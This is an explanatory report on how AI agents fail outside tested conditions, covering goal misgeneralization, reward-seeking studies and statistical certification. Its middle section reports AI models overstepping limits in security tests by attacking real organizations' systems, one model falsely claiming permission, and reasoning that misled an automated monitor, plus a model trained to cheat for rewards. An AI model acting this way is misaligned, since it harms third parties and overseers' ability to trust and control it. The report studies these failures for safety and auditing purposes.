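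Shah and colleagues give an example with no neural network, in which an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. But the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights, explain her recorded choices equally well. The table shows one of those choices and then an invented new one, with prices in arbitrary units.

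| Flight | Price | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: non-stop, night | 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| Past choice: one stop, night | 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: one stop, day | 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: non-stop, day | 4 | **−4** | 4 |
| New choice: non-stop, night | 9 | −12 | **11** |

Bold marks the winner in each list. In the past choice, the customer took the only non-stop flight, as both sets of weights predict. When two non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the one she would like least.

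An agent can have a learned "goal" in this sense without representing it internally. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour fits some unintended aim well and that the agent could have achieved the intended one, for instance after slight retraining. Observers can still easily misidentify the learned aim. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall passable. The agent carried on through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward had given its highest values to positions beside the wall, so two parts of one system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

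### Language models with the wrong aim

In an early case involving a language model, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had included a question to the user, so Gopher had learned to ask one as part of the task.

An agent can also lose an aim that its instructions state explicitly. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize the profits of a simulated hedge fund while messages and news pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the stronger models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1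 was consistently resilient across the takeover experiments. The mechanism resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic, except that the inherited error is an aim instead of a number. A few models failed only in part. They named the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the holdings they had inherited.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies two aims that are harder to separate. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. Both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers cite the CoinRun agent as a precedent.

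To separate the aims, the researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. When the copies came from late in the run, the first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. When they came from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to what the grader was said to reward as training went on. The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty produced most of the gap.

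The CoinRun remedy of adding training cases in which the old proxy fails may not work here, because a model that anticipates the grader will score well on those cases too. The released o3 had safety training, so these percentages do not describe it.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models were also told their surroundings were simulated. An outside partner had built the test environments,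 and a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The prompts set no limits on where to search.

The incidents occurred in pre-release evaluations, where the models had their ordinary safety training but not the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products, so they are not a guide to what customers encounter. The relevant certificate is the developer's own release audit, and Anthropic concedes that its auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The behaviour was rare, at least in such an extreme form. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

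The models differed in how they treated signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Before publishing it, the model wrote that this would be a real attack and unacceptable if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and interpreted nearly everything afterwards on that assumption. For example, it mistook real security scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

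An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated organization's system. Later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and the test network could reach it. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

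An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it entered a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic found this incident last and has examined it less closely.

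### Editing the evidence and running it again

The reasoning a model writes before acting may differ from what caused the action, so Anthropic *resampled* the first three incidents. Researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had seen or written, and let it continue many times to see whether its behaviour changed.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs added that the internet was real, or that it was fake | Continued outside the test environment in about 45% of runs in both cases, as without edits |
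| Mythos 5 | One line added stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted scope just before it acted | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
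| Research model | Real company's name replaced by a fictitious one | Never stopped |
| Research model | "This is real" written into its reasoning | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's system in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record added showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice added that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
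| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | Never |

The first row is the most troubling. When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real internet, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on as often as before. Opus 4.7 lacked information about authorization, since a plain notice changed its behavior a great deal while more proof that the company was real had almost no effect.

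The two scope reminders differ only in their position. Mythos 5 nearly always obeyed the instruction when it had just read it, but was much less likely to do so after three turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the other two incidents.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in resampling. The inserted evidence is artificial, another model simulates the replies from outside systems, and each rerun starts with a history of misconduct that the model may simply continue. Comparisons between edits are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

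### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic's first diagnosis is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To test for it, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three pieces that way, about 1%. For the research model, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% while it was deliberating about the question.

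Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the fresh copies saw the evidence without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Suppose the assurance leaves a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each new sign is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the chance to about 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%. In practice the chance should rise more slowly, because a faithful replica would reproduce many signs at once. But the assurance can hardly justify dismissing contrary signs throughout a run of more than 1,800 actions.

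Other results also point to bias. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, although the evidence had kept accumulating. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% instead of stopping. Anthropic also found weak hints in the model's internal activity of doubts the model had not written down, but considers them inconclusive.

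The second diagnosis is *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case because it had correctly identified its target as a real company and still did not check whether it was allowed to attack it. Mythos 5 showed both faults. Its goal remained the one Anthropic had set, and the assessment found no sign of a separate goal, coordination with other agents or an attempt to hide evidence in any incident.

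In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added the two alignment problems as preliminary findings. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July reading because it had relied on the models' written reasoning, and concluded that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on what the model wrote. Anthropic had also taken some comfort in July from the research model's decision to stop. That decision may have been luck, since the model rarely stopped within ten actions when researchers reran it from that point. Anthropic is unsure whether the model would have stopped later.

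The same written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that nothing was wrong. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### Operational failure, distribution shift or standing flaw

Anthropic believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, which supports calling them an operational failure. The models also received false information about their surroundings and no list of permitted targets. When researchers gave the research model an approved way to abandon an impossible task, the model used it in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why Mythos 5 carried on after writing that its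 target might be real. Developers also cannot count on a perfect seal, because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

The case for distribution shift starts with a gap in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no intended solution within its scope. Training had a similar gap. Many of the training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is simulated" when unsure will usually have been right, and Anthropic suspects that its models learned a bias towards that conclusion. The parallel with CoinRun is close. In a sealed exercise, a model may attack everything it can reach, so "attack what you are permitted to attack" and "attack what you can reach" lead to the same actions.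 They can lead to different actions once the environment is open to the internet, and Opus 4.7 cited reachability as its reason for thinking that the real company was in scope. Anthropic does not use the term goal misgeneralization for the incidents, and with so few runs the parallel remains an interpretation.

Shift does not explain why models reacted so differently to the same conditions. When Anthropic placed other Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, all of them held back more often than Mythos 5 did. This supports the view that Mythos 5 already had a flaw, which the unfamiliar conditions exposed. Anthropic had reported milder versions of both faults in earlier system cards. It had also dropped some relevant training from the final version of Mythos 5, including deliberately impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic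 had weak evidence at the time that these tasks made the model lazy, but it now calls the decision a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

Flawed training can produce this kind of conduct. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks to complete its tasks. It is less clear whether cheating in training caused the actual incidents. Mild biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes, but it did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

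The operational explanation is strongest for the early Opus 4.6, which kept trying to quit and could not. For Mythos 5, the explanation that fits best is a standing flaw exposed by the shift, because more signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote but left its actions much the same. Anthropic did this analysis of its own models, largely with AI graders, and has commissioned the evaluation organization METR to investigate independently.

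What an auditor should do next depends on the explanation. If the failure was purely operational, the developer can repair the environment and keep its earlier test results. If the conditions shifted, those results still hold for the conditions tested, and the auditor has to test the missing ones. If the agent had the flaw all along, the earlier results are in doubt, because the milder incidents in the system cards were evidence of a tendency whose severity the auditor underestimated.

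Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address more than one of these possibilities. Testers must confirm that each task has a solution, list what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies when a misconfigured machine makes the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

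## Why statistical guarantees fail outside the tested distribution

Even for an agent with no hidden flaw, statistical methods can quantify how much a test with no failures establishes and how far the failure rate may rise when conditions change.

The simplest certificate comes from a test with no failures. If an agent handles all 300 independent test cases correctly, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have a probability below 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of passing every case.

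If n trials produce no failures, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, as long as (1 − p)^n is no more than 0.05. For a limit of 1%, they need about 300 trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

The trials have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of 20 requests would not qualify. The trials also have to come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will handle in use. Testers can make the trials independent, but whether the distributions match also depends on airlines, customers and criminals.

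### One agent, two mixes of cases

Suppose the booking agent mishandles 0.05% of ordinary cases and 20% of cases with a cancelled flight. Cancelled flights make up 0.5% of the test cases. After approval, a wave of strikes raises their share to 10%.

| | In testing | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a cancelled flight | 0.5% | 10% |
| Failures on ordinary cases, as a share of all cases | 0.05% | 0.045% |
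| Failures on cancelled flights, as a share of all cases | 0.1% | 2% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.15% | 2.05% |
| Chance of 300 cases without a failure | 64% | 0.2% |

Only the mix of cases has changed between testing and use. The agent and the right way to handle each case are the same, so this is a pure covariate shift. The certificate was correct for the tested distribution, where the agent's true failure rate was about 15 in 10,000, far below the certified limit of 1%. In use, the agent fails about 205 times in 10,000 cases, which is about twice that limit.

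The 300 test cases contained very little information about cancelled flights. A test set of this size includes 1.5 such cases on average, and about 22% of such sets include none. If the testers had separately tested 300 cases with cancelled flights, they would have seen around 60 failures. They could then have weighted the failure rates for cancelled and other flights by the proportion of each expected during a strike, and calculated the overall rate in advance. This only works for kinds of case that someone has thought to separate, and nobody had thought of the voucher page.

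### How far the failure rate can rise

Testers who don't know the failure rate for each kind of case can still limit the damage if they know how much the mix has changed. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, d_TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the example, the event is "the case involves a cancelled flight", and the distance is 10% − 0.5% = 9.5%. Since "the agent fails" is also an event, its probability cannot differ by more than this distance:

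failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + d_TV(P, Q)

Here the bound is 0.15% + 9.5% = 9.65%, which is valid but more than four times the true rate of 2.05%. It is this loose because it allows for the worst agent compatible with the change in mix. If an agent failed on every cancelled flight and on nothing else, its failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 10%, an increase of exactly 9.5 percentage points. Nobody can tighten the bound without learning something about how the agent handles the cases that have become more common.

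In practice the testers would not know the 0.15% figure either. They would know only that the rate is probably below 1%, so their bound would be 10.5%.

A second bound uses the largest increase in how common any kind of case is. Cancelled flights have that increase, being 20 times as common in use as in testing, so the failure rate can grow at most twentyfold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a cautious certification method by Park and colleagues that relies on this fact. Multiplying the true rate of 0.15% by 20 gives a limit of 3%, much closer to the truth than 9.65%. Multiplying the certified 1% by 20 gives 20%, which is worse than the other bound.

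To certify a 1% failure rate in use by this route, the testers would have to show a 0.05% failure rate in testing, which takes 5,990 trials without a failure. The example agent would fail about nine times in that many trials, so it would almost certainly be refused certification. But testing it on 300 cases from the strike mix would reveal the problem just as well, so testers who can get realistic new cases should usually test on them.

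Both bounds require some knowledge of Q. The ratio is also infinite for a page that never occurred in testing. The total variation bound still applies to such pages. If they account for 2% of cases in use, they add at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate. But before an airline introduces the voucher page, no one knows how often it will appear.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

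A developer can have an agent output a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, instead of certifying the agent's overall failure rate. This method, called *conformal prediction*, is appealing because it works with any underlying model, however poor.

Suppose the booking agent estimates the final cost of each trip, and the developer wants a range that contains the true cost 90% of the time. In the common "split" version, the developer proceeds as follows:

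1. Take past trips that played no part in training, say 99 of them, and record how far each estimate was from the true cost.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the 90th. Say it is $40.
3. For each new trip, report the estimate plus or minus $40.

With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If the agent chooses from a list of answers, the developer can define the error as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The agent then outputs every answer for which one minus the assigned probability is no greater than the cut-off.

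The guarantee assumes only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. The new trip's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Independent cases from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The 90% is an average over all trips, so the range could contain nearly every ordinary cost and miss most of those for cancelled flights. It is also an average over the sets of past cases that the developer might have collected. Pournaderi notes that when these sets are large and the scores are continuous, about half of the sets produce a cut-off whose true coverage is below the target. A developer who wants assurance about the cut-off actually in use therefore has to aim somewhat higher than 90%.

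A strike breaks exchangeability because the new trip no longer comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. By the total variation bound, coverage could drop from 90% to 80.5%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general result that also covers data in which the past cases differ among themselves:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(Z, Z^i)

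Z is the sequence of cases, with the new one last, and Z^i is the same sequence with the new case and past case i swapped. The distance between them measures how much the swap changes the sequence's distribution. The developer fixes the weights w̃_i in advance, scaled so that they and a weight for the new case add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary conformal prediction.

The bound holds without any assumption about how the cases are related. A tighter version uses the sequence of errors instead of the sequence of cases, so a change in the inputs does not weaken the guarantee if the pattern of errors stays the same.

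The weights let a developer rely more on recent cases. Suppose each case counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.01% in total variation with each case, the formula caps the loss of coverage at 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, the cap is 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases since the change. That is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300, so the guarantee is nearly useless at first and recovers as new cases arrive. Relying on fewer cases also tends to widen the ranges.

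Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of the true values, and most of the shortfall came from a long stretch in the middle when transfers were more erratic. Weighting recent cases more heavily gave 89.0% coverage. They then shuffled the records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, and the ordinary method covered 89.9%. Since the shuffled data contained the same records, the order of the cases must have caused the shortfall.

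The loss of coverage was larger for predictions of changes in the Democratic vote across American counties between 2016 and 2020. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone, covered 74.3% of the results elsewhere.

The bound adds its loss to the permitted miss rate, which matters for safety when that rate is very low. A loss of one percentage point can raise a 10% miss rate to only 11%, but it can raise a 0.1% miss rate elevenfold, to 1.1%. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case bears no resemblance to the old ones.

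### Reweighting the old cases

When the mix of inputs has changed in a known way, a developer can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common its input is in use than it was in testing. In the strike example, each cancelled flight counts 20 times and each ordinary case about 0.9 times. The developer then finds the cut-off as before, except that each past error counts according to its weight. If the weights are right, and the right answers for each input have stayed the same, the original guarantee holds again.

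The developer can estimate the weights without any labelled cases from the new conditions. A common method is to train a second model to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If that model assigns an input a 0.8 probability of being new, the input's weight is proportional to 0.8/0.2, or 4.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests its reweighting method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using a selection rule to make some kinds of measurement more common in the test data. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had average coverage (the share of intervals containing the true value) of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the calibration data by how much more common each kind of measurement was in the test data raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The data set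 has only five input variables, and estimating such weights for web pages or free text is far harder.

Reweighting also leaves the developer with less evidence, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the result. A standard formula for the *effective sample size* is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. For the strike, the 300 test cases have an effective sample size of about 107. If those 300 included no cancelled flights, reweighting could not help, because there would be no such cases to weight more heavily.

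Pournaderi analyses a more extreme case, in which a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the data to about 1%. Its weight is 21, and methods based on the largest weight treat the data set as if it were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that this is too pessimistic. For a permitted miss rate of 5%, the relevant figure is the average weight of the 5% of new cases with the largest weights, which is 5.2 in this example. The subgroup makes up only about a fifth of that 5%, so it cannot weaken the guarantee as much as the largest weight suggests.

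No choice of weights can correct for concept shift. When the company lowers its spending limit without telling the agent, the distribution of requests stays the same, so Q(x)/P(x) equals 1 for every request and reweighting changes nothing. Some of the old labels are now wrong, and the inputs don't indicate which, so the developer has to collect new labels.

### What a certificate costs in labelled cases

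In the example, the agent had a 36% chance of failing the test even though its true failure rate was well below the limit. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for systems that act only when confident enough and otherwise hand over to a person. They define a certificate's *availability* as the chance that a system obtains it.

The main example is a system that must be right in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. A company may want a separate certificate for each tool, topic or group of patients, with at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is wrong. The table shows how many labelled cases each group needs for an 80% chance of getting a certificate. Cases where the system declines to act do not count.

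| Separate certificates | True error rate | Labelled cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of labelled cases needed per certificate rises slowly as certificates are added, but it rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the 10% limit, because telling 9% from 10% takes far more data than telling 5% from 10%. Certifying fifty groups with true error rates of 9% would take about 670,000 labelled cases in total. A system that only just meets its standard may therefore be impossible to certify in practice, and a shift that moves it closer to the limit means renewal needs many more labelled cases, even if the system still complies.

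In one test of an agent's tool calls, Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, chose the right call 83% of the time on a standard set of single-step tasks. When the required precision was 80%, the certified system could act on 79% of the calls. When it was 90%, the system could act on only 17%, or 9% if each of four categories of tool had its own certificate. The test used one fairly small model and did not include tasks with several steps.

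Priye and colleagues then changed the conditions after certification, using models that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When they made up 30% of the traffic, the old system's precision fell to 75.3%, below the 90% it had been certified for.

This is a label shift, and reweighting can correct for it if the developer knows how the label proportions have changed. With exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the guaranteed standard.

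The results were worse under concept shift, which the researchers simulated by leaving the inputs unchanged and turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors, as if the right answers had changed. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with the system acting on 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate, and the system handed every request to a person. Monitors are also slow to detect such a shift, so new labels come too late for requests already answered.

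### Security agents on another network's traffic

The guarantee can also fail completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studied agents that inspect network traffic in two steps. A language model first assigns the traffic to one of five categories, such as normal use or a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the attack variant. Each step outputs a conformal prediction set.

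Guarantees for single steps do not carry over to a whole run. If each of K steps misses the right answer with probability α, the chance of at least one miss can be as high as Kα. To keep the total at 10%, the limit for each step has to be 5% in a two-step agent and 1% in a ten-step agent. Li tested two-step agents with the 5% limit, using six open-weight models and two collections of network traffic. When the test traffic came from the same collection as the calibration cases, an average of 92.7% of runs had no miss at either step, against a target of 90%.

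For each model, Li then took the first step as calibrated on each collection and ran it on the other. The method was designed to miss the right category about 5% of the time, but in all 12 combinations, the prediction sets missed it in every one of 2,000 cases.

On the other collection's traffic, between 95.7% and 100% of the sets in each combination contained no category, compared with about 4% on familiar traffic. Calibration had produced strict cut-offs because, on familiar traffic, the models almost always gave one category a very high probability and were almost always right. For Qwen-3 32B, a category needed a probability of at least 98.8% to enter the set, but on the other collection's traffic the model never gave the right category more than 86.6%.

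An operator can detect this failure without knowing any right answers by counting empty sets, which rose from 4% to nearly 100% of cases. But the sets were empty because the cut-offs were strict. If the models had been less confident during calibration, the cut-offs would have been looser, and unfamiliar traffic could have produced ordinary-looking sets containing the wrong category. Even with the strict cut-offs, one model produced about 86 such sets in 2,000 cases.

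In most of Li's twelve combinations, the shift destroyed both calibrated confidence and accuracy. The model's first choice was right at most 30% of the time in ten of them, and 0.6% of the time in one of those ten. Li concludes that shift destroys calibrated confidence but not accuracy, based on the other two combinations, where the first choice was still right 77% to 78% of the time although the sets were all empty.

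### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Testers often have to choose between several agents, and they may be unable to tell from the same test which one is better. For example, a second booking agent might fail on 0.15% of cases of every kind, including cancelled flights. In testing, it would have the same failure rate as the first agent and the same 64% chance of passing. During the strike, it would still fail 0.15% of the time, while the first agent would fail 2.05% of the time.

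*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, these models can behave inconsistently in use, and their behaviour can vary even between training runs of the same system. Developers nonetheless often treat them as interchangeable. The CoinRun agent is a related case, because its training levels did not determine whether it would learn to seek the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

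In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to recognize tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital left out of training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Much of the variation remained after the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs.

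*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this limitation as a theorem. It compares a sound model with an altered copy that also responds strongly to some feature v, which is always zero under the test conditions. The two models give identical outputs on every possible test case, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, and no statistic computed from test outputs can distinguish them better than chance. When v appears in use, the altered model's answers change. Such a feature could be a trigger planted by an attacker or a button that no airline had on its website during the tests.

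The problem remains even if v varies slightly in testing, because the two models' scores then differ only slightly. The paper concludes that certifiers must also examine how a model reaches its answers, for instance how strongly each input feature affects them. Customers who can use a model only through a vendor's interface cannot do this, so the vendor or an auditor with access to the model would have to.

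The theorem is correct, but the remedy is less general than it seems. To recognize a suspicious response to v, the certifier needs a reference for which features should matter, which is hard to write for a language model that reads whole web pages. The proof also assumes a fixed test distribution. A tester can expose the altered model with ordinary testing by adding cases in which v appears, but both this remedy and the first require someone to suspect v.

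### When test accuracy does predict accuracy under shift

Miller and colleagues' main finding was that a model's accuracy on shifted data usually follows closely from its accuracy on familiar data, though the tumour images were an exception. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a *probit* scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%.

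On most pairs of data sets, the models lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Change in conditions | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, new test set collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Larger photographs, new test set collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
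| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so the models lose accuracy on shifted data, but they lose it predictably. A model that is better on familiar data is nearly always better on shifted data too. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. This pattern is much more regular than the total variation bound requires, since the bound allows two models with equal test scores to have very different accuracy on shifted data.

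The finding gives developers a good reason to prefer the more accurate of two models when the new conditions resemble the old, but it does not give them a certificate. Fitting the line takes labelled data from the new conditions, and a developer who has such data can test the model on it directly. The developer also has to know that the shift preserves the linear relationship, and the exceptions don't follow an obvious rule. In one set of artificially degraded photographs, fog left the linear fit almost perfect (R² of 0.990), while random noise disrupted it. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simplified mathematical model, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way input features vary together. For the tumour images, they found that artificially varying the training pictures reduced the scatter at the new hospital but did not remove it.

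The study measured average accuracy, mostly of image classifiers that made single judgements, whereas certificates for agents often concern much rarer failures. A fitted line also gives only one prediction for each test score, so it would predict the same accuracy for both booking agents during the strike, although one would fail nearly 14 times as often as the other.

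## What formal proofs and robustness certificates leave out

A formal proof that covers every input in a defined set stays valid even if some of those inputs become twenty times as common. But it shows only that the property holds if the proof's assumptions do. A change in conditions can make one of those assumptions false. The proof is then still correct, but it no longer shows that the system in use has the property.

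Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, write a typical claim about a neural network as

for every x in S, ψ(f(x)) ≤ 0

where f is the network, S is a set of inputs and ψ measures how far an output breaks a rule. If f proposes a payment, ψ could be the payment minus the spending limit. An unsuccessful search for a violation does not prove the claim, because the search may have missed one. A *complete* verifier settles the question for all of S, but for some networks the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of units. An *incomplete* verifier is faster because it only calculates a ceiling for ψ, and it may fail to confirm a true claim. With either kind, someone still has to choose S, and nothing in the proof keeps later inputs inside it.

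### A certified radius around a picture

An attacker can often alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier changes its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a defence called *randomized smoothing*, which works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy.
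2. Classify all the copies and give the most frequent class as the answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of that class and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Certify that the answer stays the same for every picture within a distance R of the original.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to bound the probabilities with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture.

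If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the top class has a probability of 0.99 against 0.01 for the runner-up, then the certified radius R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising each of them by 0.05 makes the picture slightly brighter and moves it a distance of √150,528 × 0.05, or about 19.4, which is about 17 times R. A uniform brightening of about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale, is enough to move the picture by R.

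The classifier may still recognize the brighter picture, but the proof doesn't cover it. The class probabilities alone aren't enough to extend the proof, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities at the original picture would give a different answer. More certainty about the original picture would not help much either, because with 100,000 copies the radius cannot exceed about 4σ, or 2 in this example, even if every copy gets the same class.

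An operator could instead calculate a new radius around the brighter picture. The new radius is valid because the theorem assumes nothing about where pictures come from. But it guarantees only that the classifier gives the same answer for every picture within that radius, and that answer may be wrong. Testers need labelled pictures to measure how often the certified answers are right, and the result is an ordinary test score. On ImageNet, for example, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 was both right and certified to a radius of 1.0 on 37% of the pictures.

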